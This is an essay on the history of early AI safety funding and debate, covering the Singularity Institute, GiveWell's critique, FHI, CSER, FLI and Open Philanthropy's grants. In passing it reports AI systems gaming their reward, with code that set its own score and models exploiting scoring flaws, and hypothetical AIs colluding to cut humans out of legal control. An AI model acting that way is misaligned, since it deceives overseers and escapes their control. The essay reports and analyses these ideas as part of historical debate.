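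A 2013 post at Econlib agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual and decentralised, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all. So far, the most capable AI has come from several large competing companies, which fits Hanson's picture better than one small team with a secret. That evidence does not show what will happen if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, the case Yudkowsky cared about.

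Hanson later questioned whether safety research needed much funding yet. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) pointed out that firms and nations are already more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. Their owners also have good reason to control them, since owners bear the losses when something goes wrong. He saw no reason why these methods would stop working if no single AI could outgrow the rest of the world, and asked why people should not mostly wait in that case. He repeated in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was too early for much effort, which others disputed at length.

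But people could lose control without a foom. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky feared that many AIs, none of them dominant, would cooperate to cut humans out of the legal system. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected the AIs to leave that system alone because it protected them too. It is hard to know whether the system would keep protecting people who had little left to trade, and laws that have worked for organisations made of humans are only limited evidence that it would.

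### What survives if progress is gradual

Gradual progress most weakens the local strategy, which relies on one careful team. If many groups build powerful AI at about the same time and none can stop the others, nearly all of them have to adopt safety methods.

Yudkowsky wrote that if no sudden jump came, people could switch to making sure that most AIs were Friendly, and the technical work would still be useful, since a bridge built for trucks will also hold a car. This assumes that the work is finished in time. Researchers who aim for a method that is safe against any superintelligence may have nothing ready for the weaker systems that come first. In that case, a more limited method that could be finished sooner would have been better.

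The case for early training holds up better because it doesn't depend on one project taking over the world. It depends only on the time between the first useful warning and the danger being too short to train researchers. That could also happen in the future Hanson described. He guessed that an economy with machine intelligence might double in a week to a month, so progress could be widely shared and still leave no time to train anyone.

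Suppose instead that progress is slow as well as shared. In the invented example, AI becomes worth studying in 2030 but stays controllable until 2040, so researchers have until then to finish. Working with real systems might cut their research from fifteen years to five. If training takes ten years, they must still start it in 2025, five years before AI is worth studying. If training takes only three years, they can start it in 2032, so waiting until AI is worth studying does no harm.

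If AI develops slowly, the case for starting early depends heavily on the ten-year rule, which is not well established. Even if training is short, someone has to teach the people who arrive in 2032. A small group that starts early can write the courses, learn which ideas fail, and later supervise the newcomers. That is a good reason to pay a few dozen people, but a much weaker reason to pay thousands.

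### What the institute asked donors to fund

By 2010 the Singularity Institute was making a broader request. In their paper on catastrophic risks from AI, Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended concentrating for now on work "whose benefits will compound over time". They suggested four research programmes:

- Computer scientists would study AI that can rewrite itself while keeping its goals, starting from simplified mathematical models.
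- Neuroscientists would investigate copying the brains of people with known motives into computers, and social scientists would look for laws to manage the results.
- Other researchers would model how AI might develop and what could go wrong, using economics, game theory and computer security.
- A fourth group would improve forecasting, the use of expert opinion, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race in AI.

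This field was much wider than the one in the 2006 draft and had room for people with ordinary academic careers. It also included brain emulation, although Yudkowsky had thought it unlikely that anyone would scan and upgrade a human mind before somebody built an AI.

The institute said it was too small to do all this research but wanted to get it started. It planned to expand its visiting fellows programme, extend its annual Singularity Summit conference, and write more papers with the best outside researchers it could find. The paper did not specify how much money or how many people the programmes would need, or what a donor should expect to see after five years.

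## 2006–2012: Recruiting through blogs and conferences, and GiveWell's objection

The Singularity Institute needed researchers and donors before it could start research on that scale. From 2006 it looked for both among readers of blogs about how to think. It also ran a yearly conference and invited promising people to stay for a few weeks, and Yudkowsky wrote a very long Harry Potter story.

### From reader to donor or researcher

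Yudkowsky started posting on Overcoming Bias soon after Hanson opened it in November 2006. For more than two years he wrote about evidence, probability and the ways people fool themselves, often without mentioning AI. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, where readers could also write posts, and that April he finished his main series of essays, which fans call the Sequences. The series runs to more than a million words, and anyone who read far into it came across his worries about superintelligence.

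Some readers then gave money. In 2011 Brandon Reinhart, who had been reading about the institute's programmes, pledged on LessWrong to pay for someone to attend one of its short training camps in reasoning. To help him decide whether to give more, he downloaded eight years of its tax filings. He then wrote a post, *SIAI* (the institute's initials), explaining that he would give more than he had pledged and asking other donors to say publicly why they gave.

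Other readers went to work at the institute. It took on summer interns in 2008 and began a visiting fellows programme in 2009, and many of the fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong, according to Timelines. In notes from an interview with the staff, Karnofsky (2011) recorded that the programme cost about $15,000 a month. Most fellows got only room and board, but they could try the work for a few months while the staff found out whether they were good at it. The staff said that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations, so it found donors as well as researchers. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute by November.

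Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, reached people who might never have read an essay on probability. In it, Harry has grown up with a scientist and tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment. Yudkowsky published it in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. Surveys cited in Timelines found that at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through the story. Muehlhauser thought the story was surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists.

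The institute aimed the Singularity Summit at a wider public. It started the Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a free one-day event at Stanford in May 2006, and held it every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. The Summit began charging admission in 2008 and was making a small profit by 2010. Muehlhauser credited it with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity. But the speakers covered topics from neuroscience to human enhancement, and people could enjoy a Summit without being interested in the control problem.

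### Why an AI institute taught reasoning

Yudkowsky had hoped to attract programmers with a book on rationality, and the essays largely served that purpose instead. He had also spent years defending a dangerous plan with clever arguments, so he had reason to think that intelligence alone would not protect his recruits from the same mistake.

Muehlhauser gave a more practical reason in 2012. A team to work on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of able, altruistic people large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians. The institute had neither, so it had put most of its effort into building a movement. This plan is reasonable if the movement eventually produces the mathematicians, but an organisation can follow it for a long time without finding out whether it works.

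Most readers were never going to do the research themselves, so Yudkowsky told them to earn money and donate it. In a 2009 essay he used the example of a lawyer who spends an hour helping at a soup kitchen when she could work an extra hour and donate enough to hire someone for five hours. The advice fitted his view that a few specialists could solve the problem while everyone else supported them. It also served the interests of his institute, which depended on donations, though that does not make it wrong. Effective altruists later called the practice earning to give.

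### Where the money came from

Reinhart found that a few people supplied most of the income. He had expected many small donors and a conference that lost money.

| Period | What the institute received or held |
|---|---|
| End of 2004 | About $32,000 in hand |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 in donations, which Thiel matched |
| 2007 | $323,000 from three people: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000) |
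| 2008 | Less than it spent, for the only time between 2002 and 2009 |
| 2009 | $631,794 in gross receipts |
| Year to February 2011 | $500,000–$700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | A fundraiser in which Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | A fundraiser in which several donors matched up to $115,000 |

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, therefore provided between a third and a half of the institute's income in 2010. In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart judged that the institute could not have offered the services it did without Thiel's early support, and that losing any major donor would force it to cut back.

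The staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they were spending about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to assess the scientific evidence on subjects such as diet. A donor who wanted to fund work on the control problem might not have expected so much of the money to go to other projects.

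Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had been more cautious about becoming a donor. The staff said he had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one.

### An evaluator takes an interest

GiveWell recommends charities where it thinks a donation does the most good. Its followers kept asking what it thought of the Singularity Institute, which suggests that the two audiences overlapped. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

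Some of its supporters reasoned that if a donation has even a tiny chance of helping to prevent human extinction, no ordinary charity can compete. Karnofsky compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet in exchange for an astronomically large reward that you cannot quite rule out. Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had good reason to trust the figure, but he objected to giving on the basis of a probability that nobody had any way to estimate.

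Nick Beckstead replied in a comment on the post that voting can be sensible even though a vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election. He also thought that people can be confident a probability is above some low threshold without knowing the exact figure. That may be true of the risk from AI, but it is harder to claim about the chance that one small institute will reduce that risk, and Karnofsky's doubts were mostly about the institute. In the 2011 interview, the institute's staff agreed with Karnofsky that a tiny chance of success was not a good enough reason to donate. They also said that they had no immediate plans for more money, though a project to build a Friendly AI might later cost several million dollars a year.

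### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Even if the institute designed an AI it believed to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's most able and experienced people checked the formal argument behind it, he put the chance of disaster at over 90% if anyone switched it on. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, yet they regularly prove a scheme secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. The builders of a Friendly AI would be making "the world's largest bet" on a theory they had never tested.

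Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer way to build AI. His example was Google Maps. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. It has no goal of getting anyone anywhere, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky divided the work of such a program into two steps. It first calculates which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. He believed that programmers could nearly always choose the tool version, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the rest of the control problem. If so, work on Friendly AI done before anyone had such a tool would be largely wasted.

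He had other reasons to doubt that such early work would help. Specialised programs might change the world so much that an old theory of Friendliness no longer applied to it, or developers might find that making a system useful and making it Friendly were much the same task. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant, and compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. The year before, in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn had suggested research on tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his problem with the research.

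The rest of the essay was about whether the institute did its job well. The institute claimed unusual insight into rationality, but Karnofsky saw few achievements that would show it. He wanted something outsiders could judge, such as a commercial product, a prestigious award or an endorsement from a recognised expert. Judging by their Summit talks, even Thiel and Kurzweil did not seem to share the institute's view of AI. Thiel appeared to want faster innovation in general. Most of the staff's time also seemed to go on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI.

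In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky also thought a theft that large should not happen in such a small organisation.

He advised people who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund for later grants instead of giving it to the institute. He still planned to investigate the cause itself further.

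### The replies

In June, Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools. He pointed out that the chess program Deep Blue can recommend a move, but if you ask why, the only full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a much more capable program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may have no way to check that it would work. They would be following the recommendation without understanding it, much as if the program had acted by itself.

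Telling the program to explain itself creates new problems, because somebody has to define a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and a program that scores its reports by their accuracy tells him he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

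He also denied that software is naturally limited to giving advice. Cars adjust their own stability and trading programs buy shares in microseconds, because asking a person each time would be too slow. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He replied that developers manage to make complicated software understandable all the time, and asked for examples where they had failed. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions would be hard for anyone to explain. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good ways of finding out how it made them, but neither he nor Yudkowsky knew whether they did.

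Later AI gave some support to both sides. Large language models first became popular as programs that answer questions, as Karnofsky would have expected, but companies soon had the same models carry out long tasks by themselves because customers found that more useful.

For anyone deciding whether to fund full-time researchers, Yudkowsky's more important reply was that choosing between a tool and an agent is work for a specialist. Someone has to know what people gain when a human approves each plan, and how that safeguard might fail. He argued that society trains professionals to price interest-rate options and should train some for this work too. Muehlhauser used the same point to answer the charge that early work would become obsolete. He argued that a good team would keep checking which research was likely to remain useful, rather than blindly develop one design for thirty years.

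Although this makes the case for early work easier to defend, it also makes the institute harder to judge. Karnofsky replied that a group with one narrow research task can promise particular results, and donors can check whether it delivers them. If its task is to become expert in the whole problem, donors have much less to go on, so they need better evidence that its people are exceptional. I think he was right. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked him what sort of organisation would meet his standard and how likely one was to appear within ten years if donors held their money back. That was also a fair question, because a standard that no new organisation could meet would have left nobody working on the problem.

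### What the institute conceded and changed

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and agreed with much of it, especially about the institute's past competence. In a comment on the essay, he listed what had changed since he joined the staff in September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and a list of the research problems it was working on. Three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He claimed only that the institute was reaching "a 'basic' level of organizational function".

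Yudkowsky said in the same thread that the improvements would not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. Writing the list of research problems had taken him sixteen hours, and he said that much of the rest came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. He wrote that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". As an intern, he had felt uncomfortable asking anyone to donate.

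Some of the repairs were unfinished. In the comments on Muehlhauser's longer response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, one reader passed on a friend's view that nobody should give to a charity without audited accounts. The institute was still looking for a bookkeeper to get its records in order for an audit. According to the same thread, the board had reported the theft, despite expecting donors to punish the institute, because its members did not want to keep secrets from donors. They had also learned that embezzlers often move from one charity to the next because nobody prosecutes them.

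The institute also gave up much of its recruiting. In 2012 it turned its training in reasoning into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and in December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) promised most of the proceeds to a fund for a Friendly AI team.

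On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to stop people confusing it with Singularity University. Researchers had also told it that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan name. MIRI now described itself as focused only on research.

Karnofsky's complaint that the institute did too little research probably encouraged the change, which was already under way. Muehlhauser had been reorganising the institute for months, and it had announced CFAR three days before Karnofsky's essay appeared.

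### What the early donors paid for

After several large foundations had begun to fund AI safety, Alex Flint looked back on these years to see what a small donor could learn from them. He concluded that early grants had mattered mostly through the people and culture they brought into the later field. Apart from the work on decision theory, the institute's early papers seemed to have had little influence on later research. But LessWrong had helped create a worldwide network of people interested in the problem, and many of them had made it their career.

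If Flint is right, Karnofsky was largely correct about the early research but may still have undervalued the institute, because he looked for papers, products and endorsements when most of the benefit appeared years later in other organisations. Flint's evidence is thin, though. Flint knew two people who traced their full-time work on AI safety to the summer fellows programme, and guessed that there were at least two more. He had no idea what the Summits had achieved. Some of the people who came to the subject through LessWrong might have found it anyway, and a donor in 2008 could hardly have predicted which of them would matter. Researchers later studied the community's culture more closely, including whom it put off.

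Karnofsky himself had learned about the subject from the two blogs and from talking to Vassar. The people he thanked for comments on his draft included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Cari Tuna, a philanthropist who helped fund much of the field after Karnofsky changed his mind about the cause.

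## 2005–2017: University centres and the first large donors

Karnofsky had asked the Singularity Institute for achievements that outsiders could judge. A university gives outsiders some assurance about its researchers' work, because it hires people partly on their record and surrounds them with colleagues who can criticise it. Since 2005, Oxford had housed a small group with worries similar to the Institute's. Cambridge followed in 2012, and within a few years the cause also had donors far richer than LessWrong's readers.

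### Oxford's three-year project

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had belonged to the same Extropian circle as Yudkowsky, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, was giving the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom and three other researchers for three years. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom wanted a place where people could work full-time on the largest questions about the future.

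They could not spend all their time on those questions. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that he and his colleagues sometimes had to study less relevant subjects to pay the bills, and write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Their first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the insurer Amlin supplied a fifth of FHI's funding for 2005–2016 in return for work on the models insurers use to predict catastrophes. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, only in 2011 and 2012.

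### Bostrom's book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Readers of Yudkowsky already knew much of its argument. Bostrom thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence was more likely to be fast or medium-paced than slow.

In the last chapter, Bostrom discussed who should work on the problem and when. He argued that the value of a discovery lies in having the knowledge sooner. If later mathematicians would have proved a theorem anyway, proving it today only gives the world the result some years earlier. He therefore suggested that some mathematicians and philosophers leave their timeless questions to more capable successors and work now on making sure that there will be such successors. He gave priority to problems that people must solve before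 an intelligence explosion, and to building a base of capable researchers and donors.

Yudkowsky had hoped for unproven young scientists, whereas Bostrom was also addressing people with established careers. But Bostrom's reasoning applies to safety research too. If researchers in 2035 would solve a control problem in time, solving it in 2015 gains little, and the mathematician could just as well have kept working on the theorem. The argument works only for problems that later researchers would solve too late, and nobody in 2014 could reliably identify those problems.

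The book reached people whom the Singularity Institute had not reached. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

The Cambridge centre began with a conversation in a taxi in the summer of 2011, when Jaan Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that he had never met anyone who took the danger so seriously, let alone anyone with such a practical background in software. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who also worried about dangerous technology. He introduced the two men, and in November 2012 the three announced the Centre for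 the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn, but saw no good reason to be confident that humans would fare reasonably well once superior machines arrived. Tallinn compared work on the risk to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even if a crash is unlikely and the belt might not help. The comparison is a little generous to the research, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and engineers have tested seat belts in crashes, while the research takes up whole careers and nobody could yet test its results.

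The founders announced CSER before they had premises or long-term funding. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops and part of an FHI manager's time, much of which was spent writing grant applications. Stephen Hawking and other famous academics joined the advisory board within months. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement. CSER later grew to a full-time team of fourteen, who also studied biological and environmental risks.

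### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which started in Boston in 2014. Volunteers led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark ran it. FLI's *AI conference* (2015) brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people could speak frankly.

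An open letter followed, calling for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook Yudkowsky had singled out in 2006, and Tom Dietterich, president of the main scientific society for AI. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, saying he agreed with these leading researchers that AI safety was important.

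It was less clear what the signatories had agreed to. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) admitted that its staff did not know how many of them meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. The staff saw grounds for concern either way, because if the signatories did mean this, experts were worried, and if they did not, people well placed to examine the danger had not been doing so. That lack of examination is a fair argument for paying somebody to look, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. Since the letter was taken to support concern whatever its signatories meant, it should not count for much.

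FLI invited proposals in early 2015, and about 300 teams and individuals applied. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. Musk's gift supplied about $6 million. The other $1,186,000 came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell had created with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

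The projects covered a wide range:

- Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led separate projects on how AI systems could learn what people value.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on AI that explains its decisions.
- Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million for a joint centre on AI policy.
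- Heather Roff received $136,000 to study human control of autonomous weapons.
- AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, received $49,310, which Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, said would help pay for one part-time researcher.

Dewey, who had moved from FHI to run the programme, told Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, that a nuclear power station has one engineer to make the reactor more efficient and another to make sure it does not blow up. Most people would accept this argument for leaving safety to specialists. But the safety engineer works at the power station and can inspect the reactor, while most of the grant winners worked at universities and had no say in what AI companies built.

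### Did the money attract relabelled work?

Yudkowsky had feared in 2006 that a sudden hundred million dollars would attract scientists who merely rewrote old proposals. Applicants to FLI asked for nearly $100 million in total, but FLI had about $7 million to give and could turn most of them away. Its programme was therefore a much milder test of his fear than $100 million in grants would have been.

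Some of the evidence fits his fear. FLI had estimated how many first-round proposals were of high quality by asking its reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals with help from Dario Amodei and found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate implied. They also thought it fairly likely that some winners could have found money elsewhere, which suggests that part of the programme paid for research that would have happened anyway.

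Other projects had little to do with superintelligence. One team was to study who is liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. FLI had asked for this kind of work, including research on law, economics and weapons, so only part of the $7 million was spent on the control problem.

Open Philanthropy was impressed by the proposals overall and pleased with the panel's choices. It could not publish the rejected applications, so outsiders cannot count how many were old projects under a new name. The winning projects do not look like the false solutions Yudkowsky expected, though Open Philanthropy admitted that it might never know with confidence how far they had succeeded.

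The programme had a different problem, which he had not predicted. FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, yet applicants had to write long proposals for these sums. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method that was then transforming AI. A demanding application may deter people who only want money, but it also deters researchers who can easily get funding elsewhere. In 2015 those researchers included many of the people who best understood deep learning.

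### Karnofsky changes his mind

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015. Its staff had interviewed senior computer scientists and searched for sophisticated arguments that the risk was not worth preparing for. They found the arguments largely unconvincing and thought many critics were still attacking the idea of a resentful machine.

They still saw a substantial risk that later researchers would make early work redundant. But many AI researchers in a survey had given a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs within ten years, and building a mature research field might take longer than that. They also still listed Karnofsky's old argument about tools as an uncertainty. In September 2016 he published an essay on three subjects about which he had changed his mind, including the importance of risks from advanced AI.

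He had only partly changed his mind about MIRI. That year Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered some of its best recent work. Most were about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and two of the four read each of the four written papers. Eight outside academics also reviewed the papers. Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer.

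Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. The most capable systems have since come from deep learning, which strengthens this criticism.

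MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but it left a donor with almost no basis for judging the work. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy wondered whether this was because he understood it better. He might equally have stayed with the subject so long because he found that kind of work promising.

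Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget. It made the grant partly because its own assessment might be wrong, and partly because MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values when almost nobody else was discussing it. It also credited MIRI with inspiring other useful researchers. Karnofsky had given little weight to such benefits in 2012, but they now helped to justify the grant, although MIRI's main work still did not convince him.

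In the same year Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million, eleven times the size of MIRI's grant, to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. Its researchers would study systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn this partly by watching people's behaviour. Russell could train doctoral students, publish where other AI researchers would read the work, and offer recruits a normal academic career, none of which MIRI could easily do.

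MIRI did better in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million. By then, a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed "logical induction" very favourably for Open Philanthropy. It was the one result that no outsider had examined in 2016. That one review made a large difference, which shows how few people could judge the work.

| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
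| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 teams, through FLI | About $7 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | About $5.5 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |

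The FHI grants also paid for work on pandemics and other risks.

### How Oxford's institute closed

FHI used this money to grow to about 40 staff. But the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

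Sandberg blamed the closure on gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Staff had counted 308 emails between the university's approval of one small grant and the day they could spend it. The university said only that it had decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research. Bostrom told Ough he had heard that the university lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

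Some of FHI's own people thought it shared the blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed it before he ran CSER, wrote that it had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg conceded that FHI had neglected university politics.

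In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, then concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom said the university told him the email had played no part in the closure.

Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group, had survived in the same faculty, which suggested that FHI's own behaviour had contributed to its closure. That comparison is weaker now because the Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025. CSER has lasted longer. It became part of a larger Cambridge institute in 2023, and in May 2026 its new director was warning of a nuclear arms race.

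## 2014–2020: The debate over starting early or waiting

In 2015, a journalist for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* asked Andrew Ng about the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. He replied that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day be dying of pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He repeated the comparison at a conference the following March, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

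Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he did not know how anyone could usefully work on something so distant. These two claims need separate answers, because a problem can be close and still too vague to work on.

Stuart Russell responded mainly to the claim about time. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong analogy, since many people are trying to build more capable AI and nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a fairer analogy would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

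The asteroid comparison is generous, though, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and date of impact, and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. In another of Russell's comparisons, retold by TIME, aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30–50 years, and they receive an out-of-office reply. This is closer to the position in 2015, since nobody knows what the aliens will be like, and it is harder to say what humanity should do before they land.

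### Securing a machine nobody has designed

Some readers of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog agreed that superintelligence would be dangerous but saw no point in working on the problem yet. They argued that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them.

Alexander replied in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He was over 95% confident that, barring some earlier disaster, AI would eventually overpower humanity unless its goals matched ours. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, and about as confident that people should start it now.

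Alexander argued that some problems, such as wireheading, affect whole classes of minds, whatever their detailed design. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate themselves and lose interest in everything else. He also remembered a program meant to evolve better code that instead produced code that set its own score to an absurdly high number. He would have been extraordinarily surprised if future AI used neither learning from reward nor formal mathematical decision-making, so he thought researchers could study the weaknesses of both without knowing the design. He did not expect anyone in 2015 to write a conscience that could be loaded into a machine in 2075.

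This answer has held up fairly well for wireheading, because companies train their leading models partly by reward, and the models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring. Alexander's worry about Pascal's mugging has held up less well. He thought a hacker could control an AI with a version of the mugging that threatens an enormous punishment instead of promising a reward. That assumes an AI that multiplies probabilities by payoffs and acts on the result, and large language models do not obviously work like that. In 2015, researchers could not have known which of the two problems would turn out to matter.

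Alexander also explained that he would not leave the work to people with real systems to test because their tests might mislead them. Evolution never gave animals a defence against heroin, because for hundreds of millions of years nothing was clever enough to make it. An AI might likewise behave well with the intelligence of a dog or a human, then go wrong once it was clever enough to reprogram its own reward.

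This is his best reason for starting early, because it applies even if progress is slow. But if experiments on weaker systems cannot be trusted, it is hard to see why theories that early researchers develop without any experiments should be trusted more.

His other reasons were about time. AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days or months, and even without such a jump there might be little time to prepare. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 2040, which was 25 years away, but philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution.

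### A few bright people

The same year, Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed respected AI researchers who took the risk seriously, among them Russell, Richard Sutton and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. He was tired of articles that quoted the same few sceptics as if they spoke for the field. But he also argued that the sceptics and believers barely disagreed. In his account, both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary work and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and they differed only in which point they emphasised.

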